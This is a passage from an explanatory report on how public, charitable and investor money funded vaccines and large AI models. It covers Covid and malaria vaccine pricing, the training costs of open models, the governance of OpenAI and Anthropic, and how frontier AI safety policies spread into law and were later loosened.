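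Having one large licensee created another weakness. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, relied on the Serum Institute of India for most of its early supply. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government, which was not bound by the institute's supply contracts, stopped most exports for months.

Public money also helped fund the mRNA vaccines. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, funded partly by NIH grants, found how to alter mRNA so that it did not provoke harmful inflammation. Government and university scientists worked out how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. The US government spent at least $31.9 billion to develop and buy mRNA Covid vaccines. Of this, $29.2 billion paid for doses, and only about $337 million went to the underlying research before the pandemic.

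Purchase contracts therefore gave the government far more bargaining power than research grants did. The government ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer in July 2020, before the main trial had begun, and agreed to pay $1.95 billion only if regulators authorised the vaccine. It used its bargaining power mainly to get doses early, and did not secure low prices for other countries or for later years. In 2023, when the government stopped buying for the whole population, Pfizer and Moderna set American list prices above $100 a dose.

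Moderna said in October 2020 that it would not enforce its Covid patents during the pandemic. No other company quickly produced a copy, because Moderna did not share its manufacturing methods. Afrigen, a South African company in a WHO programme, reproduced the vaccine from public information by early 2022, but only in laboratory quantities. Releasing data freely was enough to undercut Celera, which sold data, but a manufacturer that has only a vaccine's sequence still needs years of work to make the vaccine.

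The US government and Moderna also disagreed over who had invented the vaccine. The NIH said three of its scientists had helped design the mRNA sequence, but Moderna filed a patent application that named only its own employees. A share in the patent would have let the government license the invention to other manufacturers. Moderna abandoned the application in late 2021, saying it wanted to avoid a distraction, so no court settled the dispute. The NIH did better with an earlier invention, the method of stabilising the spike protein. It and its university partners had sought patents on the method before the pandemic. In 2022, Moderna paid $400 million for past use of the method and agreed to pay royalties on later sales.

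Oxford's deal changed the price of only one vaccine, though that vaccine reached a great many people. Johnson & Johnson made a similar no-profit promise, but Pfizer and Moderna did not, and both raised the prices they charged the European Union in 2021. The companies with the most effective vaccines had no need to adopt not-for-profit pricing, although for a few months it had seemed that it might become the norm in a pandemic.

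Since 2025 the US government has withdrawn much of its support for mRNA vaccines. That May it cancelled more than $700 million in awards to Moderna for pandemic influenza vaccines. In August Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, ended 22 projects worth nearly $500 million, arguing that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. Madad's *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake* calls the decision a dangerous reversal of scientific progress. The vaccines prevent infection only briefly, but they have protected people well against severe illness, and a manufacturer can redesign one within weeks.

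In December 2025, CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, replaced a small part of the money with up to $54 million for Moderna's influenza vaccine. In return, Moderna promised that in a pandemic it would reserve a fifth of its production for poorer countries at an affordable price. The much larger American purchases of 2020 did not have this condition.

### Malaria: two vaccines and two falling prices

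Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, most of them African children under five. WHO recommended the first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, in 2021 and a second, R21, in 2023. GSK developed RTS,S with PATH and other partners, and Oxford developed R21 with the Serum Institute. Each effort used public, charitable and company money, so neither vaccine was purely public or private.

The trial results for R21 and RTS,S are hard to compare directly. *Efficacy and safety of RTS, S and R21 malaria vaccines in children* (Nurani, Kadernani and colleagues, 2026) combined four trials of RTS,S and found a 32% reduction in the risk of a first episode of malaria. The one large trial of R21 found a 68% reduction. But the R21 figure covers 12 months, while the RTS,S trials lasted from 12 to 45 months, and the protection from both vaccines fades. Two of the four RTS,S trials enrolled babies only a few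 weeks old, while the R21 trial enrolled no child under five months. The 32% figure also leaves out the largest RTS,S trial, which had more than 15,000 children, because its results were in a different form.

For these reasons, Nurani and colleagues do not formally compare RTS,S and R21. WHO's *Malaria vaccines (RTS,S and R21)* (2026) notes that nobody has tested the two against each other, and that each reduced cases by more than half in the first year. R21 might still be better, since it carries more of the malaria protein that the immune system needs to recognise, but the trials cannot show whether it is.

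The evidence of protection against severe malaria and death is stronger for RTS,S than for R21. Ghana, Kenya and Malawi gave RTS,S to more than two million children between 2019 and 2023, and deaths among children of eligible age fell by 13%. The R21 trial recorded only 12 cases of severe malaria in a year. *Efficacy and Response of R21/Matrix-M in Malaria Vaccine* estimated the protection at 67%, but the result was also consistent with no protection.

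Price and supply therefore mattered more than efficacy in choosing between the vaccines. In *Malaria vaccines for children*, Moorthy named price and supply as R21's two main advantages when WHO was preparing to approve it for purchase.

| | RTS,S | R21 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | GSK, transferring production to Bharat Biotech of India | Serum Institute of India |
| Price per dose before the latest agreement | About €9.20 | $3.90 |
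| Agreed price per dose | €5.50 | $2.99 |
| When buyers should get it | Early 2027 | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Four-dose course at the agreed price | €22 | $11.96 |

The R21 prices come from *UNICEF, Gavi deal slashes malaria vaccine price to $2.99 per dose* (Ravelo, 2025). The RTS,S prices come from *Gavi and Unicef Secure Lower Malaria Vaccine Price* (allAfrica, 2026), which reports a cut of about 40%.

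GSK had promised to charge no more than 5% above its costs for RTS,S, but the vaccine still cost more than twice as much as R21. A no-profit or low-profit pledge limits what a company earns on each dose but does not reduce production costs. GSK needed a cheaper factory, and in January 2021 it agreed to transfer production to Bharat Biotech (PATH, 2021). Bharat has since invested more than $200 million in factories, product development and the transfer. In June 2025 the two companies pledged to bring the price below $5 by 2028 (GSK, *Price of world's first malaria vaccine (RTS,S) for children in endemic countries*).

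Competition from R21 probably added to the pressure, since the pledge came less than two years after WHO recommended the cheaper vaccine. But GSK had agreed to the transfer before R21's trials were finished, so Oxford does not deserve credit for the whole reduction.

Advance payments brought the latest price cuts. IFFIm, a fund that supports Gavi, sells bonds to investors and repays them with money that governments have pledged over many years. This let Gavi offer each manufacturer cash early in exchange for a lower price later. UNICEF (2025), which buys the vaccines for Gavi, expected the R21 agreement to save up to $90 million, enough for 30 million more doses. The RTS,S agreement should save about $50 million between 2027 and 2029, but UNICEF can't buy at the new price until WHO has approved a new factory. The announcements don't give the size of the advance payments, so it is hard to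 judge how good a bargain donors got.

Public and nonprofit work changed the market for malaria vaccines. Countries can now choose between two, and UNICEF had delivered more than 74 million doses by October 2026. For diseases of poor countries, charities and governments now commonly pay for much of a vaccine's development, an Indian company makes it, and Gavi buys it. GSK, one of the largest vaccine companies, has also turned to an Indian manufacturer for RTS,S. The way vaccines are priced in rich countries has not changed.

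WHO reported in February 2026 that there was now enough vaccine, but that most countries were vaccinating fewer children than planned because they lacked money. The United States has withheld $600 million that Congress had approved for Gavi. CIDRAP's *Quick takes* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio wants to resolve the dispute. Gavi had cut its target to 70% of eligible children in areas with moderate or high transmission. A grant of up to $214 million from the charity evaluator GiveWell would raise the target to 85% if Gavi's board approves it in December, according to allAfrica's *Gavi Seeks Sh28bn Grant to Expand Malaria Vaccination in Africa* (2026).

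## Two ways to pay for large AI models: public or charitable funds, and investors

The Gates Foundation's $70 million grant paid for a meningitis vaccine that African countries can keep using for decades. But rivals usually surpass a large AI model within a year or two, and its replacement costs more to train. An organisation that wants to keep up therefore needs a growing source of money. Several public and charitable projects have built language models without one and have stayed well behind the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic turned to investors for funding.

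### What a training run costs

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage. Software then compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A large model trains on trillions of tokens.

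Each parameter needs about six arithmetic operations per token. A multiplication and an addition help make the prediction, and about four more operations work out the correction. So the size of a training run is roughly:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

(In some models each token passes through only some of the parameters, and then only those count.)

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the Swiss public model of the same name as an open model for many languages. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

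Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, converts a number of operations into dollars by dividing it by the number a chip performs in an hour and multiplying the result by the chip's hourly rent. The kind of Nvidia chip that trained Apertus can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the table uses an assumed speed of 30% of that maximum. The assumed rent is $2 an hour.

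| | Apertus | A model at 10<sup>26</sup> operations | A model at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size compared with Apertus | 1 | 16 times | 79 times |
| Chip-hours | 5.9 million | 94 million | 470 million |
| Cost | $12m | $190m | $940m |

Companies rarely publish these numbers for their best models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and has projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The middle column is therefore a low estimate for a frontier model in 2026, and the last column is a guess at a large one. Newer chips perform more operations for the same rent, so $940 million is probably too high. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch's data to estimate that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of OpenAI's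 GPT-4 in 2023.

Larger training runs don't always produce better models. Each of OpenAI's main models used to take roughly a hundred times more computing than the last. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> operations in its first stage of training alone. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that OpenAI broke the pattern after GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing. One Epoch analyst believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

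Besides the final training run, a company pays for experiments, failed attempts, staff and the computers that run its models for customers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At its 2026 rate, Anthropic spends the estimated cost of training Apertus in less than three hours.

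### EleutherAI and BLOOM

In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, but sold access to it instead of releasing it. Volunteers who met on the chat service Discord decided to build a free equivalent and called themselves EleutherAI. They compiled a large collection of text, the Pile, and in February 2022 released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters. CoreWeave, a cloud company, supplied the chips.

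GPT-NeoX correctly guessed the last word of a passage 72% of the time on one test, compared with 75% for the largest version of GPT-3. That was impressive for a group with hardly any money, but it came 20 months after GPT-3, and OpenAI was by then selling versions that followed instructions much better. EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute in 2023 and stopped trying to match the largest commercial models. Its Pythia project released 16 small models, each saved at 154 points during training, so that researchers could see when a model learned or memorised something. Companies also used the Pile, part of which turned out to be a collection of pirated books that later featured in authors' lawsuits.

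The French state gave the BLOOM project time worth about €3 million on a public supercomputer. More than 1,000 researchers joined the project, which the company Hugging Face coordinated. The model came out in July 2022 with 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages. Anyone could download it, under a licence that prohibited certain uses.

BLOOM's training took slightly more computing than GPT-3's, but its English was generally worse, partly because it was trained on only about 2 tokens per parameter. Weeks after its training began, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed amount of computing. By that rule, BLOOM's computing would have been best used to train a model with 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. OpenAI had also trained GPT-3 on too few tokens, but it could afford to train a better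 model soon afterwards, whereas the BLOOM team had one large grant of computer time and had already started using it.

Researchers used BLOOM to study languages that companies had neglected. It never had a large public audience, and ChatGPT appeared four months later.

### Olmo and Apertus

The most persistent charitable effort is Olmo (originally OLMo), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. Olmo 3 came out in November 2025. Particle.news' *Allen Institute for AI Releases Olmo 3 With Full Model-Flow Transparency* lists what Ai2 published: the weights, saved versions from each stage of training, and a 9.3-trillion-token dataset. Olmo is therefore a fully open model, and its permissive licence lets companies use it in closed products.

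| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, for comparison | 2020 | 175bn | 300bn | 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20bn | 472bn | 5.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176bn | 366bn | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Apertus | September 2025 | 70bn | 15tn | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Olmo 3, largest version | November 2025 | 32bn | About 6tn | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

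Ai2 estimated that training the largest Olmo 3 cost about $2.75 million in rented computing, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. In Ai2's own tests, a version trained to reason step by step came close to models from Qwen 3, a family that the Chinese company Alibaba also gives away, with about a sixth of the training tokens. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, a departing member of the Olmo team described the models as "far from the frontier in performance", even for their size, though he thought they were influential.

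The Swiss team released the weights, code and saved stages of training for Apertus, along with what was needed to reconstruct its training data. The team left out pages from websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to collect their content, including pages collected before the request. About 40% of the training data was in languages other than English. Apertus averaged 67.5 in the project's tests of everyday reasoning and language understanding, compared with 67.3 for a Llama model of the same size that Meta had released 14 months earlier. It did less well on mathematics and programming. The telecoms company Swisscom made Apertus available to business customers.

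These projects are most useful to researchers. A researcher checking whether a model derived an answer or reproduced it from its training data has to be able to search that data. Commercial developers seldom publish theirs, even when they release a model's weights, so Olmo and Apertus have few serious competitors for such work.

People who just want help writing a letter or a program have little reason to choose a model built with public or charitable funds. Linux competed with products that cost money, but people can also download free language models that companies spent far more to develop, so charging nothing gives a public or charitable project much less of an advantage.

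For a larger project, Ai2 is receiving $75 million from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, and $77 million from Nvidia over five years to build open models that help scientists, according to Jon Peddie Research. The combined $152 million would pay for about a day and a half of Anthropic's computing. Nvidia's contribution resembles IBM's spending on Linux, since demand for chips grows when more laboratories build models. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that the project's computers are now running.

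The institute has also lost its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and its chief operating officer, though its chairman told GeekWire that existing commitments were not affected. In October 2026, Ai2 released new software for training large models, as well as a small model that writes scientific reports. For the small model, it described only the weights as open.

### Could public computers train a frontier model?

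Apertus was trained on Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer with 10,752 of the chips used in the estimates above. If weather forecasters and all other users gave up their time on it, Alps would need about a year to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 similar chips, would need about two years, and by then the model would be well out of date.

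Governments built these machines for many users to share. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that the United States began in 2024, also divides computing time among many projects, and companies donate part of that time. Small allocations suit a university group testing an idea on a small model, but nobody can combine hundreds of them into one large training run.

The European Union announced a more ambitious plan in February 2025, a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. A site of that size could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under six weeks, even with chips no faster than those in Alps. But private investors are to pay for much of the plan, and companies will want their share of time on the machines.

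Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. A government could rent or buy enough of the rest for a single frontier model. This would cost several hundred million dollars, about as much as the public draft of the human genome or the Landsat 8 satellite.

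Staying at the frontier would be much harder. Anthropic has recently been spending almost $40 billion a year on computing, not far below the entire NIH budget, and Epoch AI finds that this spending has been growing fourfold annually. No legislature is likely to approve such increases for a research programme, and a private charity could not pay for them.

### OpenAI, from charity to public benefit corporation

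OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, wanted a laboratory "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI later said it had received only about $135 million in donations, less than $45 million of it from Musk.

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing. They discussed forming a company with Musk, who wanted majority ownership and control, according to OpenAI. He later suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and left the board in February 2018.

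In 2019 the nonprofit OpenAI created a company that could take investment but limited what investors could earn. The earliest investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later and eventually committed about $13 billion. The nonprofit's board still controlled the company and had no duty to make money for investors.

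In November 2023, the board used its power to dismiss Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. His removal also put at risk a deal in which many of them were about to sell shares. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Microsoft and the employees had no right to overrule the board, but the company would have been worth little without its staff and computers.

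OpenAI then proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part of its plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In October 2025, the company became a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and received about 26% of its shares, while Microsoft held about 27%.

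OpenAI's foundation gave up its claim on profits beyond the cap in return for a fixed stake in the company. The exchange is probably a good one if OpenAI becomes a very successful ordinary business, but a poor one if advanced AI produces the enormous profits that the cap was designed for.

Musk sued OpenAI, arguing that it had betrayed its founding purpose. A jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The court dismissed the case, and Musk said he would appeal (Gulf News, *Backed by elite VCs, Anthropic races toward Wall Street*). OpenAI had raised $122 billion that spring at a valuation of $852 billion. It does not plan to go public until 2027.

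### Anthropic and the largest share sale on record

A group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic as a company in 2021, without first being a charity. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, up from $9 billion about five months earlier. Investors put in money at a similar pace.

| 2026 | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| February, private investors | $30bn | $380bn |
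| May, private investors | $65bn | $965bn |
| November, public sale and a private sale alongside it | Nearly $120bn | About $1.5tn |

The February figures come from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026), and the May figures from Anthropic (2026). *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that November's public offering was the largest ever, ahead of SpaceX's in June. The offering's total comes from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) and includes about $2 billion that went to existing shareholders. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after costs.

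Anthropic had already raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in cash, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's October filing with the US stock-market regulator. Ortutay calls the company unprofitable under standard accounting rules, but Mowshowitz calls it profitable because it took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year. He attributes its reported loss of about $80 billion to notes that investors could convert into shares. The notes rose in value with the shares, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out nothing.

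The money is mostly for future bills. Anthropic has signed contracts that commit it to spending about $900 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. At its recent rate of spending on computing, $900 billion would last more than 22 years, so the contracts make sense only if the business keeps growing very fast.

Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with chips or computing, and they also bought shares in the private sale. Broadcom also offers to lend Anthropic money for equipment payments. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Their shares carry no general vote, but their contracts specify when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay the rent.

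### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's public purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share, which it uses to elect four of the company's seven directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company.

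Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote. The seven co-founders jointly control another special share, which carries 50.1% of that vote. Together they own roughly 9% of the company, at about 240 million ordinary shares each, but they can normally outvote everyone else. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the special share follows the public's vote if most of the founders cannot agree. It lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the arrangement for 90 days.

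| | OpenAI, since October 2025 | Anthropic, since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The OpenAI Foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses four; the founders can decide the other three |
| Who chooses the foundation's directors or the trustees | The foundation's existing directors | The existing trustees |
| What public or outside shareholders can do | Own shares, but not choose the board | Cast 49.9% of general votes, which count for little unless the founders are split |
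| Who can act against the foundation or trust | State attorneys general can enforce its charitable duties | The founders and employees together can overrule it |

In principle, OpenAI's foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust, because it appoints the company's whole board. But when the new structure began, nearly all the foundation's directors were also directors of the company, so they were supervising themselves. Anthropic's trustees are separate from its board, so they can judge the board's decisions from outside.

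Choosing directors is a slow way to control a company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust could stop the release of a model only by persuading the directors to do so or by replacing them.

The trust has not always used its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the four board seats it fills became vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie. The trust could have gained a majority at any time by filling the seat.

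People have long questioned whether shareholders could simply remove the trust. The lawyers who helped design it explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could change its powers, and that the required majority would rise over time. They presented this as a safeguard for an experiment. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the agreement governing the trust was still secret in October 2026, shortly before the share sale.

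Mowshowitz concludes that under the structure for the share sale, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree. Anthropic created a class of shares that gives employees a vote on certain limited matters. This is an improvement if the main danger is an investor who wants faster profits. It helps much less if the founders make a bad decision, because the employees also own shares and may side with their leaders, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

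Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Of the four trustees, one runs a health charity, one runs a national security think tank, one used to run the US central bank, and one teaches physics at Harvard. They are well qualified to notice that a company is badly managed, but it is less clear that they could tell when a model was too dangerous to release, at least without help from the people who built it.

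### Was investment the only way to stay relevant?

OpenAI's early finances support the argument for raising money from investors. Donors gave it about $135 million over several years, which would not cover one frontier training run today. A safety-focused developer without a frontier model can't study the strongest systems before anyone else does, and governments and competitors give its views less weight. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its filing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI and says it will lose to rivals if it doesn't.

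The public and charitable models came out later than their commercial rivals and used less computing, and more volunteers would not have closed those gaps. In 2022, EleutherAI was about 20 months behind OpenAI and had used less than a fifth as much computing. Apertus appeared two and a half years after GPT-4 and used perhaps a third as much.

But a project can matter without being at the frontier. The Olmo researcher who left Ai2 thought its work had been influential in ways that its performance could not explain. EleutherAI's Pythia models are still useful for studying how training works, although any current chatbot would outperform them. An organisation whose purpose was to advance safety research could have done much of it on models that cost a few million dollars, and shared everything.

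It could not have learned much that way about abilities that appear only in the largest models, or set an example that competitors felt commercial pressure to follow. Since no government offered to pay, investment was probably the only way to build frontier models year after year. There were other ways to contribute to safety, though, and by building such models OpenAI and Anthropic also increased the competition that they say makes safety harder.

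### Did the money change the mission?

OpenAI's founders promised to publish their research freely. The company now keeps its best models proprietary, and when it released GPT-4 in 2023 it would not disclose even the number of parameters. The change of mind began before investors arrived, so they alone don't explain it. In January 2016 the co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to his colleagues that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open", and Musk agreed.

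The limit on profits is better evidence, because OpenAI chose that rule itself in 2019 and dropped it in 2025, when it wanted investment on normal terms. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a share sale, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to loosen their 2025 agreement.

Anthropic has kept its legal purpose and given outside investors very little control. According to its filing, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The filing also warns of catastrophic risks to humanity, though Mowshowitz found this discussion brief and thought it played down the risks. He reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier models unless the rest of the industry does.

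The money has also increased how much these organisations can give away. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a fund for charitable donations and other work on its mission. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. But the value of these gifts depends on the share price, so Anthropic's charitable work now depends on its commercial success.

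Anthropic's bills are more likely to put pressure on it than shareholder votes are. It has $70.7 billion due within a year, so a long delay to a new model could leave it paying for computers that bring in no revenue. That makes any promise in its safety policy to hold back a model more expensive to keep. Google never had a vote at Mozilla, but Mozilla still went to court to defend Google's payments to it.

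## How safety practices spread between AI companies, and how they weakened

Anthropic's bills make it expensive to hold back a model. Even so, in September 2023 it became the first company to publish a policy on when it would hold one back. Governments have since written parts of that policy into law. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the policy's strongest promise.

### What a frontier safety policy contains

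METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. In this published document, a company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and says that it will test for them at set times. It also lists the protections it must have in place before it trains or releases a model with any of those abilities.

Anthropic set its biological weapons threshold at models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use such a weapon. These models needed filters to block dangerous requests and tighter security to stop thieves from copying their weights. If the protections were not ready, Anthropic would have to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" such models without adequate safeguards.

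METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Limits on how people can use a dangerous model | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
| Defined capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
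| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Naver set no conditions for halting development. The last row matters because a company that tests half-heartedly can miss a dangerous ability, and then none of the other protections apply.

### From one company's document to law

Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. OpenAI said in October that it was writing a policy, and released it in December. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, days before a second summit in Seoul.

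Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Nobody had the power to enforce these promises, and by METR's count eight of the twenty companies still had no such policy at the end of 2025.

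SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. They must also report serious incidents to the state and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. Each company still chooses its own thresholds, so it would break the law by ignoring a strict framework but not by adopting a lenient one and following it.

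The European Union's code of practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, risk levels must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached, so that a company can't define its thresholds only after passing them. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

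| | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The 20 companies that signed | Developers with over $500m in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Companies that sign; the AI Act also binds those that don't |
| What they do with the policy | Publish it | Publish it and follow it | Follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
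| If the risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | Follow whatever the company's own policy requires | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| Largest fine | None | $1m per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue, under the AI Act |

### How much of this was Anthropic's doing

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the companies' policies as a foundation for the laws in California and Europe, and for a similar one in New York. The policies share a structure, and Anthropic's was first. But most of the companies that published one later had a deadline to meet, which is a simpler explanation for their behaviour than Anthropic's example.

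Meta published its safety policy 17 months after Anthropic, in the week before the Paris summit. Microsoft and Amazon followed within days. All three said their policies fulfilled the promise made in Seoul. They could have copied Anthropic's approach at any time in those 17 months, so the timing suggests that the Seoul promise prompted them to publish.

Anthropic is more likely to have directly influenced OpenAI, which acted within three months and competes with it for the same researchers. But the British government made its request during those months, and METR was discussing the idea with several companies.

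The wording of the companies' safety policies suggests that they drew on more than one earlier policy. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons refers to people with "a basic relevant technical background", which is close to Anthropic's phrase. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" resembles Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", and Microsoft grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI first did. By 2025, a company writing its first safety policy had several examples to borrow from.

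Anthropic probably mattered most at the beginning. Officials find it much easier to ask for something a leading company already does, because its competitors can't easily call it impossible. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 before it passed, a year after California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that much of the industry opposed. Without Anthropic, another company would probably have tried METR's idea, perhaps some months later. Many of the twelve policies might not exist without the summits. Similarly, a few enthusiasts proposed the genome laboratories' rule on daily release, and it took hold when funders made it a condition of their grants.

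### Publishing a policy and following it

The policies changed what companies did in at least one area. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model would help an amateur build a biological weapon, so it added the filters and security its policy required. This took work from many teams with other priorities, and people at Anthropic doubt it would have happened without a public commitment. Two months later OpenAI applied similar protections to one of its products.

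Anthropic has also missed its own requirements. In a 2024 review published in its change log, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some of the tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Others were not designed to establish the policy's safety margin, which was meant to leave room for a model to grow sixfold before the next test. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

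In May 2025, shortly before it first applied its stricter security standard, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The old wording may have been unrealistic, because defending against a skilled employee with authorised access is very hard, but the change meant that the company met a standard it had just made easier.

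Other companies have done worse. xAI missed its own deadline for finishing its safety policy, and in July 2025 it launched Grok 4 without a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before the document describing its safety tests, and a group of British MPs accused it of breaking its Seoul promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its policy seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the policy did not require them in that case.

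These examples can't show how often companies comply. Anyone can see whether a company has published a document, but few outsiders can check whether it tested a model properly. The failures that become public are therefore mostly missing documents and problems that companies choose to disclose.

### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, rewrote the policy and dropped the company's promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were not ready. Earlier versions had already loosened the promise in smaller ways.

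| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause, except in an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless competitor about to cause a catastrophe |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widens the exception to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause; adds safety roadmaps and risk reports |
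| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause if it chooses |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |

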